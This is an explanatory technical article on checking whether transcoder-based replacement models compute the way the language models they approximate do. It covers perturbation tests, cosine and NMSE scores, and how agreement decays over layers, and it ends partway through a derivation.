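# Perturbation-response agreement between replacement models and the networks they approximate

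## Replacement models and why matching outputs is not enough

A replacement model is an imitation of a neural network that is easier for people to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, trace a computation through the replacement model and then attribute its steps to the original network. Perturbation-response agreement is a way to check that attribution. The researcher makes the same change inside both models, records how the later layers of each shift, and scores how closely the shifts agree.

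Researchers compare how a replacement model and the original network respond to perturbations because the two can produce the same output through different internal computations. The local replacement model, the version they study most closely, matches the original exactly on the prompt it was built for, even if it computes the output differently.

### What a transformer computes, and why its neurons are hard to read

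Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates that a layer makes at one token position in roughly this form:

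$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The first update comes from the attention layer, which moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, called the attention pattern, and uses them to mix a linear transformation of those tokens' vectors into the current position. The second update comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers and applies a nonlinear function to each (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero). These intermediate numbers are the neurons, and a second matrix maps them back to a vector of the original length. Transformers also rescale the vector by dividing it by a measure of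 its size, called the normalization denominator, which changes whenever the vector does.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. An analyst therefore can't label them with a single concept, such as the colour blue. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this hypothesis as unproven for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

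### Transcoders

One response to polysemantic neurons was the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few "features", each of which tends to stand for one concept. Sparse autoencoders make the contents of an activation readable, but they help much less in explaining how an MLP turns one set of features into another. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a typical feature is a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it depends on the input.

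Their answer was to train a substitute for the MLP itself. Two earlier groups had proposed the idea without exploring it. A transcoder is a wide, sparse layer that takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, which sets how strongly a given input activates it. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which the feature writes to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

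$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where the first term rewards accurate prediction and the second pushes most activations to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade between them.

Transcoders make the links between features simple. Leaving attention aside, an early feature's contribution to a later one is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is fixed by the transcoders' weights, so only the activation depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues also found no loss of interpretability. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

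A transcoder of this kind, whose features write only to the output of the layer they read from, is a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced replacement models that use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ for the predicted MLP output,

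$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and returns zero if it is below. Because of the sum, features from all layers up to $\ell$ jointly predict the output of layer $\ell$. Training fits all layers at once, again with a penalty that keeps few features active.

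Cross-layer writing shortens the chains an analyst has to follow. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version showed a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each boosting the next. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues see this as both a benefit and a drawback. If the original network does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the CLT's graph leaves that process out, so its causal structure differs from the network's.

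The case against neurons has weakened since 2025. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons, with both the encoder and decoder vectors aligned to the same neuron. In late layers, these features account for more than half of all feature activations. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, though neurons become harder to interpret when weaker activations are included. Transcoders are still the standard choice for building replacement models, but their features are more similar to neurons than the original motivation for transcoders suggested.

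### From transcoder to replacement model

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder's prediction for the output of every MLP in the network and leaves the attention layers unchanged. It then processes text on its own. Features at layer 1 activate, and their predicted output enters the residual stream. Attention acts on the result, features at layer 2 take the updated stream as input, and so on to the final token prediction.

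Normalized reconstruction error is roughly the share of the true MLP outputs that a transcoder's features fail to reproduce when the original network supplies the inputs. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active per token (the L0), and an error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest CLT had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

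The output match is a harder test because the replacement model has to run on its own activations. An error at layer 3 gives the features at layer 4 inputs they never saw in training. On the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token agreed with the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts from short passages of pretraining-style text and kept only the tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" cases that any decent replacement model would get right. The figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Barez and colleagues add that it comes from one fairly small model and that a top-token match is a coarse measure.

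*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter network giving the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own task prompts. These prompts are so different that a comparison with the 50% means little. The study uses the match to rule out poor decomposition as the reason a certain circuit did not show up at that scale. Such a match does make it unlikely that the transcoders lost information the answer depends on, but they may not carry that information along the same path as the original.

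### The local replacement model and the attribution graph

A copy that disagrees with the original on half of a test set makes a poor basis for explaining what the original did on one particular prompt. Researchers therefore patch the copy for the prompt at hand. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which looks for signs of planning in the open-weight Qwen-3 models, sets out the construction for per-layer transcoders, and it works in the same way for CLTs:

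1. Run the original network on the prompt and record every MLP output, attention pattern and normalization denominator.
2. Swap each MLP for its transcoder.
3. At each layer and token position, compute the error term $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

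The result matches the original exactly on that prompt. The input to the first layer is the same in both models, so the features take the activations they had in step 1, and the prediction plus the error term equals the true MLP output. The second layer then receives the same input as in the original, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Step 4 fixes attention and normalization, so the only remaining nonlinear operations are the features' own thresholds. The input to each feature is therefore a weighted sum of earlier activations.

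That property lets researchers draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the copy explains them, and the graph does not explain why attention went where it did. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it by each node's estimated influence on the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example, a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation on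 the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In it, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Why the exact match says nothing about mechanism

The outputs match exactly because of the error terms. Suppose someone replaced the transcoder at some layer with an arbitrary function $g$ and set the error term to the constant $\text{MLP}(x) - g(x)$. The output of that layer on the prompt would still be exactly correct, even if $g$ returned zero for every input. That extreme case would be easy to detect, because the graph would consist largely of error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues score graphs by how much influence comes from those nodes. But this score would not reveal a transcoder that had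 small errors and the wrong mechanism.

Now add a small change $\delta$ to the layer's input. The original MLP's output changes by $\text{MLP}(x+\delta) - \text{MLP}(x)$. In the copy, with a per-layer transcoder, the change is

$$[\text{TC}(x+\delta) + e] - [\text{TC}(x) + e] = \text{TC}(x+\delta) - \text{TC}(x)$$

The error term cancels, and what remains depends on how the transcoder behaves around the prompt, which the match at $\delta = 0$ does not determine. The frozen denominators add a second difference, because the original model recomputes its denominators when the vector changes and the replacement model does not. Telling the two models apart therefore requires changing either the input or an activation inside the network.

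Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near a chosen point and becomes less accurate farther away. The comparison conveys why the model is "local", but it slightly overstates how well the model matches the original network. A first-order Taylor approximation has the correct slope at the chosen point by definition, whereas the construction of the local replacement model guarantees only the correct value there, and its slope depends on training.

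Better reconstruction narrows the gap but does not close it. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned an input-output function that differs from the original model's on unfamiliar inputs. Perturbations often create such inputs.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model computes its outputs by the same steps as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the problem with sorting algorithms. Many different procedures can sort a list, and the result is the same whichever one ran. Olah thinks the field took on this problem without quite noticing when it moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. Sparse autoencoders describe what activations contain, so a readable description that fits the activations is not misleading, even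 if it is awkward to use. Transcoders describe computation, and a readable description that is accurate on normal data can still be wrong about how the network computes its outputs.

Olah also gives a counterargument. A transcoder has to predict the true output of every layer, and two sorting procedures that had to agree on the contents of memory after each step would very likely be the same procedure. This limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the network's mechanism, though Olah goes on to build a toy case in which one diverges anyway. The limit is looser for CLTs because a feature at layer 1 can supply part of the output of layer 10 directly, bypassing the layers between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds this kind of shortcut in a toy model with a known mechanism.

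*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point by comparing a replacement model to a model organism, such as a laboratory mouse studied to learn about another animal. Results from the replacement model apply to the real network only to the extent that the two work alike, and matching outputs cannot establish that they do.

How much this matters depends on what people do with the graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds attribution graphs for individual steps of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that separate sound steps from faulty ones. A detector based on these patterns could work even if the graphs were unfaithful, as long as the distortions were regular. But the paper also aims to interpret the patterns as signatures of the underlying errors, which requires the graphs to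 describe the network.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* depends on faithfulness more heavily, because its claim that larger Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme before they reach the end of the line is about mechanism from the start. Its evidence therefore includes changes to the original network. When the study suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and boosted those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, against roughly 60% accuracy on rhymes without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

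Experiments of this kind support only the links that researchers chose to test, but an attribution graph implies thousands of others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore set a broader standard, under which a researcher could ideally predict how perturbing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. They found that predictions came reasonably close to this standard a few layers downstream of a perturbation but fell well short many layers downstream.

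## How the test is run and scored

### Causal abstraction, the source of the idea

Before transcoders existed, researchers judged simplified models by intervening on them. The practice comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model counts as an accurate summary of a more detailed one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the theory to neural networks and explained it using the example of a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

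In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the hypothesis is that a network first computes $x+y$, stores the sum at some internal location $L$, and then adds $z$. The network and this algorithm both output 6 on the input (1, 2, 3), but so would any other way of adding. The researcher therefore runs the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) with its intermediate sum set to 9, the value it takes on (4, 5, 6), and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the vector at $L$ with the one the network produces there for (4, 5, 6). If $L$ holds $x+y$ and the rest of the network uses it that way, the output is 12. If $L$ held only $x$, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The hypothesis about $L$ holds if the two outputs match for every pair of inputs.

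Trained networks tend to pass such tests only partly. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks this way, both of which judge whether one sentence follows from another. The more accurate network, which was right about 88% of the time, partly matched the proposed logical algorithm. The other, at 46%, showed no sign of matching it. Partial matches need a graded measure. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to approximate abstractions, using the accuracy of interchange interventions to measure how nearly an abstraction holds. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes this flexibility as an advantage because explanations need different degrees of faithfulness in different contexts.

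The test is based on the principle that a system's causal structure consists of facts about what would happen if someone intervened on it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) starts from this principle and trains a network until its internal structure realizes a chosen simple model. A replacement model is instead a simplified model that has to match a given network.

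Ameisen and colleagues describe their replacement model as similar in spirit to causal abstraction, but note that the earlier methods usually need a task specification or other supervision. In the addition example, a person has to propose the algorithm and then search the network for where it stores the sum. A replacement model needs neither step. Training produces its features without a hypothesis about a task, and the model keeps the original's residual stream, so the vector at a given layer and token position in one model corresponds to the vector at the same place in the other.

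Because the test is this general, how much its result means depends on which perturbations the researcher picks. The addition algorithm has a few variables with a few possible values, so a researcher could in principle try every swap. The residual stream can change in endlessly many ways, so researchers have to sample perturbations and average a score over them. An interchange intervention also inserts only vectors that the network produced on some input, whereas an added perturbation may create a vector that the network never produces.

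### Running both models on the same change

The case studies that accompany attribution graphs test particular mechanisms, such as the path from "Texas" to "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues compare the internal states of the local replacement model and the original network under a broader set of perturbations, including some unlike anything in normal text, in an appendix on the replacement model's faithfulness. They call the result an imperfect measure of the replacement model's quality.

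The test starts from the local replacement model for one prompt, with its error terms in place, so the two models agree exactly before anyone changes anything. The researcher chooses a layer and a single token position and makes the same change $\delta$ to both models there. Both then compute their remaining layers, using the attention patterns recorded on the unperturbed prompt. At each later layer $\ell$, the researcher subtracts the activations of the unperturbed run from those of the perturbed run. The result is the response:

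$$\Delta^\ell = x^\ell(\delta) - x^\ell(0), \qquad \hat\Delta^\ell = \hat{x}^\ell(\delta) - \hat{x}^\ell(0)$$

Here $x^\ell$ stands for the original's activations and $\hat{x}^\ell$ for the replacement model's. The score compares $\hat\Delta^\ell$ with $\Delta^\ell$.

The two unperturbed runs are identical, so subtracting the unperturbed activations doesn't change the difference between the two models. It does mean that the difference is judged relative to the responses instead of the full activations, which can be much larger. For example, suppose the unperturbed activation is (100, 0), the original's response is (3, 4) and the copy's response is exactly opposite, (−3, −4). The perturbed activations are (103, 4) and (97, −4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.997, while the responses have a cosine similarity of −1.

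Real networks show the same effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which studies whether language models can notice vectors injected into their activations, tracks the cosine similarity between a single model's perturbed and unperturbed residual streams. The similarity drops at the injection and then returns toward 1 over the following layers, while the component along the injected vector decays exponentially. Any two lightly perturbed runs would therefore look alike on this measure by the late layers, even if their responses differed.

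### What to perturb, and by how much

Ameisen and colleagues use three types of perturbation. They add either a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream, or they perturb an upstream feature, meaning one whose effects reach the later layers where they measure.

A feature is most sensitive to changes along its encoder vector $w$. A change $\delta$ moves the feature's activation before the threshold by the dot product $w \cdot \delta$, which for a $\delta$ of fixed length is largest when $\delta$ points along $w$. Ameisen and colleagues describe encoder directions as the most sensitive dimensions of the replacement model. The original network has neurons instead of encoder vectors, and these may be most sensitive to other directions, so a change along $w$ can produce a strong response in the replacement model and a weak one in the original. The mismatch should be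 smaller for features that are near copies of single neurons, which Shabalin and Piotrowski found to be common.

A push in a random direction typically moves any one feature much less than a push of equal length along that feature's encoder vector. The dot product between a random unit vector and a fixed unit vector in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the random push moves the feature about thirty times less when $d = 1024$. Ameisen and colleagues note that random directions may fall into relatively inactive dimensions, which the model uses little.

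A different kind of experiment supports treating random directions as a special case. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects vectors that represent concepts into a model at particular positions in a text and tests whether the model can report where. As a control, it repeats the experiment with random vectors of matched size, in 180,000 trials for each of three models. The models named the right position in 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of these trials, far below their accuracy with concept vectors, and reported an injection no more often than when there was none. Perturbations of equal size can thus affect a network very differently, so agreement between a replacement model and the original on random directions would be weak evidence that they agree on the directions that carry concepts.

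Perturbing an upstream feature changes how strongly that feature writes its decoder vectors. Those vectors were trained so that their sums reproduce the original network's MLP outputs, so a change along them resembles the updates that later layers normally receive. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider this the most "on-distribution" of the three types of perturbation, meaning the closest to what occurs in the network on real text. Their main results come from perturbing features in layer 5 of the 18-layer model, and they also report results for other layers and the other types of perturbation.

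Because upstream features come from the dictionary under test, perturbing them cannot isolate a concept that the network uses but the transcoder never learned. Random directions do not depend on the dictionary, which is a reason to keep them in the test even though their effects are less natural.

Cross-layer transcoders complicate the test because one feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original network, layer 3's output may partly be a reaction to layer 2's. A researcher who adds both of the feature's vectors to the original network then counts its effect twice, once through the added vector and once through the network's own reaction. In their feature-level experiments, Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance up to a chosen intervention layer and letting the network run freely after it. In the whole-model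 test, they average the upstream-feature results over the choice of intervention layer.

The size of the perturbation also needs a rule, and a fixed length is a poor one. The residual stream in many models grows roughly exponentially in size from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer model too, so a vector that is large at layer 2 may be negligible at layer 15. The introspection study therefore scales the added vector to the size of the activation it changes:

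$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,u$$

where $h$ is the activation, $u$ a unit vector and $\alpha$ the relative strength. When Ameisen and colleagues compare CLTs with PLTs, they face the further difficulty that the same increase in a feature's activation can write vectors of different lengths in the two. They scale the change to each layer 5 feature separately for each sample, so that layer 6 changes by a constant proportion of its magnitude.

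Another option is to rotate the activation vector toward the chosen direction while keeping its length constant, as *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) does to separate the effect of direction from that of size. Rotation would be particularly useful for comparing a replacement model with the original. Adding a vector usually changes the activation's length, and because only the original recomputes its normalization denominators, the two models then rescale differently from the start. Rotation would largely remove this difference at the perturbed layer, though later layers could bring it back.

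### Two scores and the identity that links them

Cosine similarity measures whether two responses point the same way. With $\Delta$ for the original's response and $\hat\Delta$ for the replacement model's, it is

$$c = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat\Delta}{\|\Delta\|\,\|\hat\Delta\|}$$

It is 1 when the responses point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Their lengths cancel out. The normalized mean squared error (NMSE) depends on length as well:

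$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\|\Delta - \hat\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

An NMSE of 0 means a perfect match. A replacement model that did not respond at all would score 1, because the numerator would equal the denominator.

Suppose the original network's response is (3, 4), which has length 5. The table gives scores for several possible responses from the replacement model, where $r$ is the length of the replacement's response divided by the length of the original's.

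| Replacement model's response | Cosine similarity | $r$ | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.08 |
| (1.5, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the original network's response is (3, 4), a replacement model's response of (6, 8) has the right direction but twice the right length. Its cosine similarity is 1, but its NMSE is also 1, the same as for a model that did not respond at all. A response of (4, −3) has the right length but is perpendicular to the correct response, and its NMSE is 2.

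The two scores are not independent. Expanding the squared difference gives

$$\|\Delta - \hat\Delta\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + \|\hat\Delta\|^2 - 2\,\Delta\cdot\hat\Delta$$

Since $\Delta \cdot \hat\Delta = c\,\|\Delta\|\,\|\hat\Delta\|$, dividing by $\|\Delta\|^2$ leaves

$$\text{NMSE} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc = (1 - c^2) + (r - c)^2$$

The second form splits the error into two terms. The first, $1 - c^2$, depends only on direction, so rescaling the response cannot reduce it, and NMSE can never be lower than this term. The second, $(r - c)^2$, also depends on length and vanishes when $r = c$, so a response that points slightly the wrong way gets its best NMSE when it is somewhat too short. At a cosine of 0.8, for instance, a response of the correct length scores 0.40, and one at 80% of the correct length scores 0.36. Ranking replacement models by NMSE alone therefore gives a small advantage to those that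 respond too weakly.

The identity also implies that a replacement model does better than no response at all (NMSE below 1) only if $r$ is between 0 and $2c$. At a cosine of 0.8, its response must be less than 1.6 times the true length, and at a cosine of 0.3, less than 0.6 times.

All of this assumes that the denominator is the squared size of the original's response. The lower limit would not apply if a researcher divided instead by the size of the unperturbed activations or by their variance over a dataset. Ameisen and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4 for one layer after the intervention, which fits the definition used here. At a cosine of 0.8 the lower limit is 0.36, and an error of 0.40 means that the replacement model's response is either as long as the original's or 60% as long. This fit does not prove which denominator they used.

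The reported figures are averages, but the identity holds for each pair of responses separately. If half the samples had a cosine of 1 and half a cosine of 0.6, the mean would be 0.8, but the lower limit on the average error would be 0.32, not the 0.36 that a cosine of 0.8 on every sample would give. A typical response length inferred from the two averages is therefore only a rough estimate.

The choice of denominator also affects how to interpret Ameisen and colleagues' remark that NMSE is sensitive to the scale of the perturbation. Suppose the denominator is the squared size of the true response. If both models responded linearly, doubling the perturbation would multiply both the squared error and the denominator by four, leaving NMSE unchanged. Any sensitivity would then mean that at least one model responds nonlinearly. With the unperturbed activations as the denominator, doubling the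 perturbation would multiply NMSE by four even between two linear models, so the sensitivity would not show whether either model is nonlinear.

The same formulas can also be used to compare the two models without a perturbation. *DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], substitutes all 32 for the corresponding MLPs without error terms, and generates images for 512 prompts. It then computes the cosine similarity and mean squared error between the final outputs of the copy and the original, before a decoder turns them into pictures. These scores measure how well the copy reproduces the original's outputs on its own, but not whether the two would change in the same way when perturbed.

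### What the choices decide

Discussing earlier work on circuits, Ameisen and colleagues note that faithfulness metrics can be highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices in how researchers ablate components. The whole-model test also involves several choices like these, and each one narrows what the score measures.

Freezing attention narrows the test more than any other part of the procedure. Normally, a perturbation changes which tokens the attention heads draw from, and those changes affect every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed in both the original network and the replacement model. This is the right comparison for judging the transcoders, because a replacement model with fixed attention could hardly match a network whose attention changed. But a high score would not show that the local replacement model predicts how the original network would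 respond to the same perturbation if its attention could change.

The copy's normalization denominators are frozen and the original's are not, which may be why the sizes of their responses differ so much even when the directions are clearly related. The score therefore combines errors from the transcoders with errors from the frozen denominators. A researcher could separate them by freezing the original's denominators too. Any remaining disagreement would come from the transcoders, and the improvement would show how much error the freezing had caused.

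Another choice is whether features that are inactive on the prompt may activate. Attribution graphs contain only active features, so a test of the graph alone would keep the others at zero. Ameisen and colleagues let them activate, so their test covers the whole replacement model. The two choices can give very different results because of the JumpReLU threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.9, so its activation is 0. Raising the input by 0.2 makes the activation jump from 0 to 1.1. The original's MLP has no matching jump, because its neurons typically respond continuously. But keeping inactive features at zero would prevent the copy from showing effects that the original has, such as the activation of "California" features when a researcher replaces "Texas".

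The choice of which layer to perturb and which to measure determines how much computation lies between them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by default perturbs layer 2 and measures at the second-to-last layer. This puts as many layers as possible in between while avoiding the last one, which is known to behave atypically. A single late measurement suits a study of how one network responds to a disturbance, but it would not show where two models diverge. Ameisen and colleagues measure at every layer after the perturbation, and the resulting curve shows whether the disagreement arises at once or builds up gradually.

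The score also depends on what is measured at each layer. The description of the subtraction refers to "activations", which could mean the residual stream or the MLP outputs. At the next layer, the residual stream still contains the perturbation, which is identical in the two models whatever the transcoders do, while the MLP outputs contain only the layer's response to it. Just after the perturbation, scores will therefore tend to be higher on the residual stream than on the MLP outputs, regardless of transcoder quality.

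### What a null comparison would add

A null comparison gives the score that a replacement model would get if it captured nothing about the mechanism. For NMSE, a score of 1 is one such reference. Cosine similarity has no equally reliable reference. Two random vectors in a thousand-dimensional space have a cosine near 0, but a network's activations tend to vary along a limited set of directions, so two unrelated responses may still be similar.

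The simplest null model would be a copy of the original whose MLPs ignore the perturbation. As an example without attention, suppose the original's MLP reacts to a perturbation $\delta$ with a vector perpendicular to $\delta$ and three-quarters as long. The original's response in the residual stream is the sum of the two, which is $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times as long as $\delta$. The null model's response is just $\delta$, so its cosine similarity with the original's response is $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and its NMSE is 0.36. A researcher who measured a cosine of 0.8 on the residual stream would therefore need to know how strongly the original's MLPs had reacted before concluding that the transcoders had reproduced any of that reaction. On MLP outputs, this null model would have no response and an NMSE of 1, so a cosine of 0.8 would be much stronger evidence that they had.

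A researcher could also pair each response of the original network with the replacement model's response to a different perturbation. An average cosine of 0.4 across these mismatched pairs would be the score for moving in the network's usual directions without tracking the particular change. Ameisen and colleagues report comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes and between CLTs and PLTs. These help in choosing among replacement models, but they cannot show how much of the score all the candidates would get even with mismatched pairs.

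The null needs to be chosen carefully, as work on single networks has shown. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) re-examined experiments that measure how much a small language model's output changes when researchers perturb its activations in different directions. In earlier work, the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders had seemed to disturb the output far more than they should. An earlier set of baseline directions had involved subtracting the original activation, which the paper describes as a flaw. With an improved random baseline that does not use the original activation, the effect of the errors no longer looked abnormal, although some variation between layers remained.

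Using several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* compares three kinds of candidate feature directions with three kinds of non-feature directions. The non-feature directions include random ones and the principal components of activations on 10,000 short text samples, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. Principal components are a harder comparison than random directions because the network uses them. For a replacement model, a researcher could compare the agreement for perturbations along upstream features with the agreement for perturbations of the same size along principal components. Better agreement on the features would suggest that the transcoders fit the network most closely along the feature directions. Equal agreement would suggest that they approximate the MLPs about as well in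 any commonly used direction, whether or not the features correspond to steps in the network's own computation.

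## How agreement falls with depth

Ameisen and colleagues ran the whole-model test on their 18-layer research model, with dictionaries (full sets of transcoder features) of up to 10 million features. One layer after a change, the local replacement model responds much as the original does. The match worsens over the following layers, much more in the size of the response than in its direction.

### One layer after the change

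The main text of Ameisen and colleagues' paper reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an NMSE of about 0.4 one layer after the intervention. That cosine is at the top of the range in the appendix, which reports about 0.6 to 0.8 for the 10-million-feature dictionary, depending on which layer they perturbed and which of three types of perturbation they used. At a cosine of 0.8, the replacement model's response is 37 degrees from the true response, and 64% of its squared length lies along the true direction. At a cosine of 0.6, the angle is 53 degrees and the share is 36%.

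By the NMSE identity, direction accounts for 0.36 of the 0.40 and length for the other 0.04, so the relative length $r$ is 1 or 0.6. A response of about the right size therefore fits both the cosine and the NMSE. Because of rounding, the cosine could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 and the NMSE from 0.35 to 0.45, which would allow relative lengths from roughly 0.4 to 1.3. These ranges rule out a response twice as long as the true one, which would have an NMSE of 1.8 at a cosine of 0.8.

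Both figures are averages, so a few responses could still be much too long. NMSE is never negative, which limits how many. If the average NMSE over samples is 0.4, at most 22% of the samples can have an NMSE of 1.8 or more, even if all the others match perfectly.

The same identity shows that the NMSE of 0.4 cannot describe every condition in the appendix. At a cosine of 0.6, the NMSE of a single pair of responses is at least 0.64. An average cosine of 0.6 could accompany an average NMSE of 0.4 only if the samples split into near-perfect matches and near-total failures. The two main-text figures are better read as a favourable case than as typical of all perturbations.

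### Direction fades slowly and size can fail

Ameisen and colleagues found that the discrepancies compound significantly over later layers. Agreement on the direction of the response falls gradually, and similarly for CLTs of all sizes. The effect on the magnitude of the response can be "catastrophically detrimental", and it is worse for larger dictionaries.

Part of this contrast comes from the different ranges of the two scores. A cosine can't fall below −1, and for two unrelated responses it would usually be near zero or somewhat above it, whereas NMSE has no upper limit. The table gives the NMSE for three cosines and several relative lengths.

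| Relative length $r$ | Cosine 0.8 | Cosine 0.6 | Cosine 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | 22 |

Once the response is five times too long, its direction hardly affects the score. A modest error per layer is enough to make it that long, since a response that grows 20% too much at each layer is about six times too long after ten layers.

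A response that is too short but has a positive cosine always has an NMSE below 2. Very large errors in size therefore mean that the replacement model responds too strongly. One possible reason is that the original network dampens disturbances and the replacement model does not. *Detecting the Disturbance* found that the component along an injected vector decays exponentially over later layers, and Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive parts of a network could dampen a perturbation. They suspect, however, that the frozen normalization denominators cause these large errors.

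### How a small disagreement grows

The growth is easiest to follow with per-layer transcoders, leaving attention and normalization aside. Let $x^\ell$ be the original's residual stream at layer $\ell$ in the perturbed run, $\hat{x}^\ell$ the replacement model's, and $G^\ell = \hat{x}^\ell - x^\ell$ the gap between them. The unperturbed runs are identical, so $G^\ell$ is also the difference between the two responses, and its squared length is the numerator of the NMSE. One layer later the gap is

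$$G^{\ell+1} = G^\ell + \big[\text{TC}(\hat{x}^\ell) - \text{TC}(x^\ell)\big] + \big[e^\ell(0) - e^\ell(\delta)\big]$$

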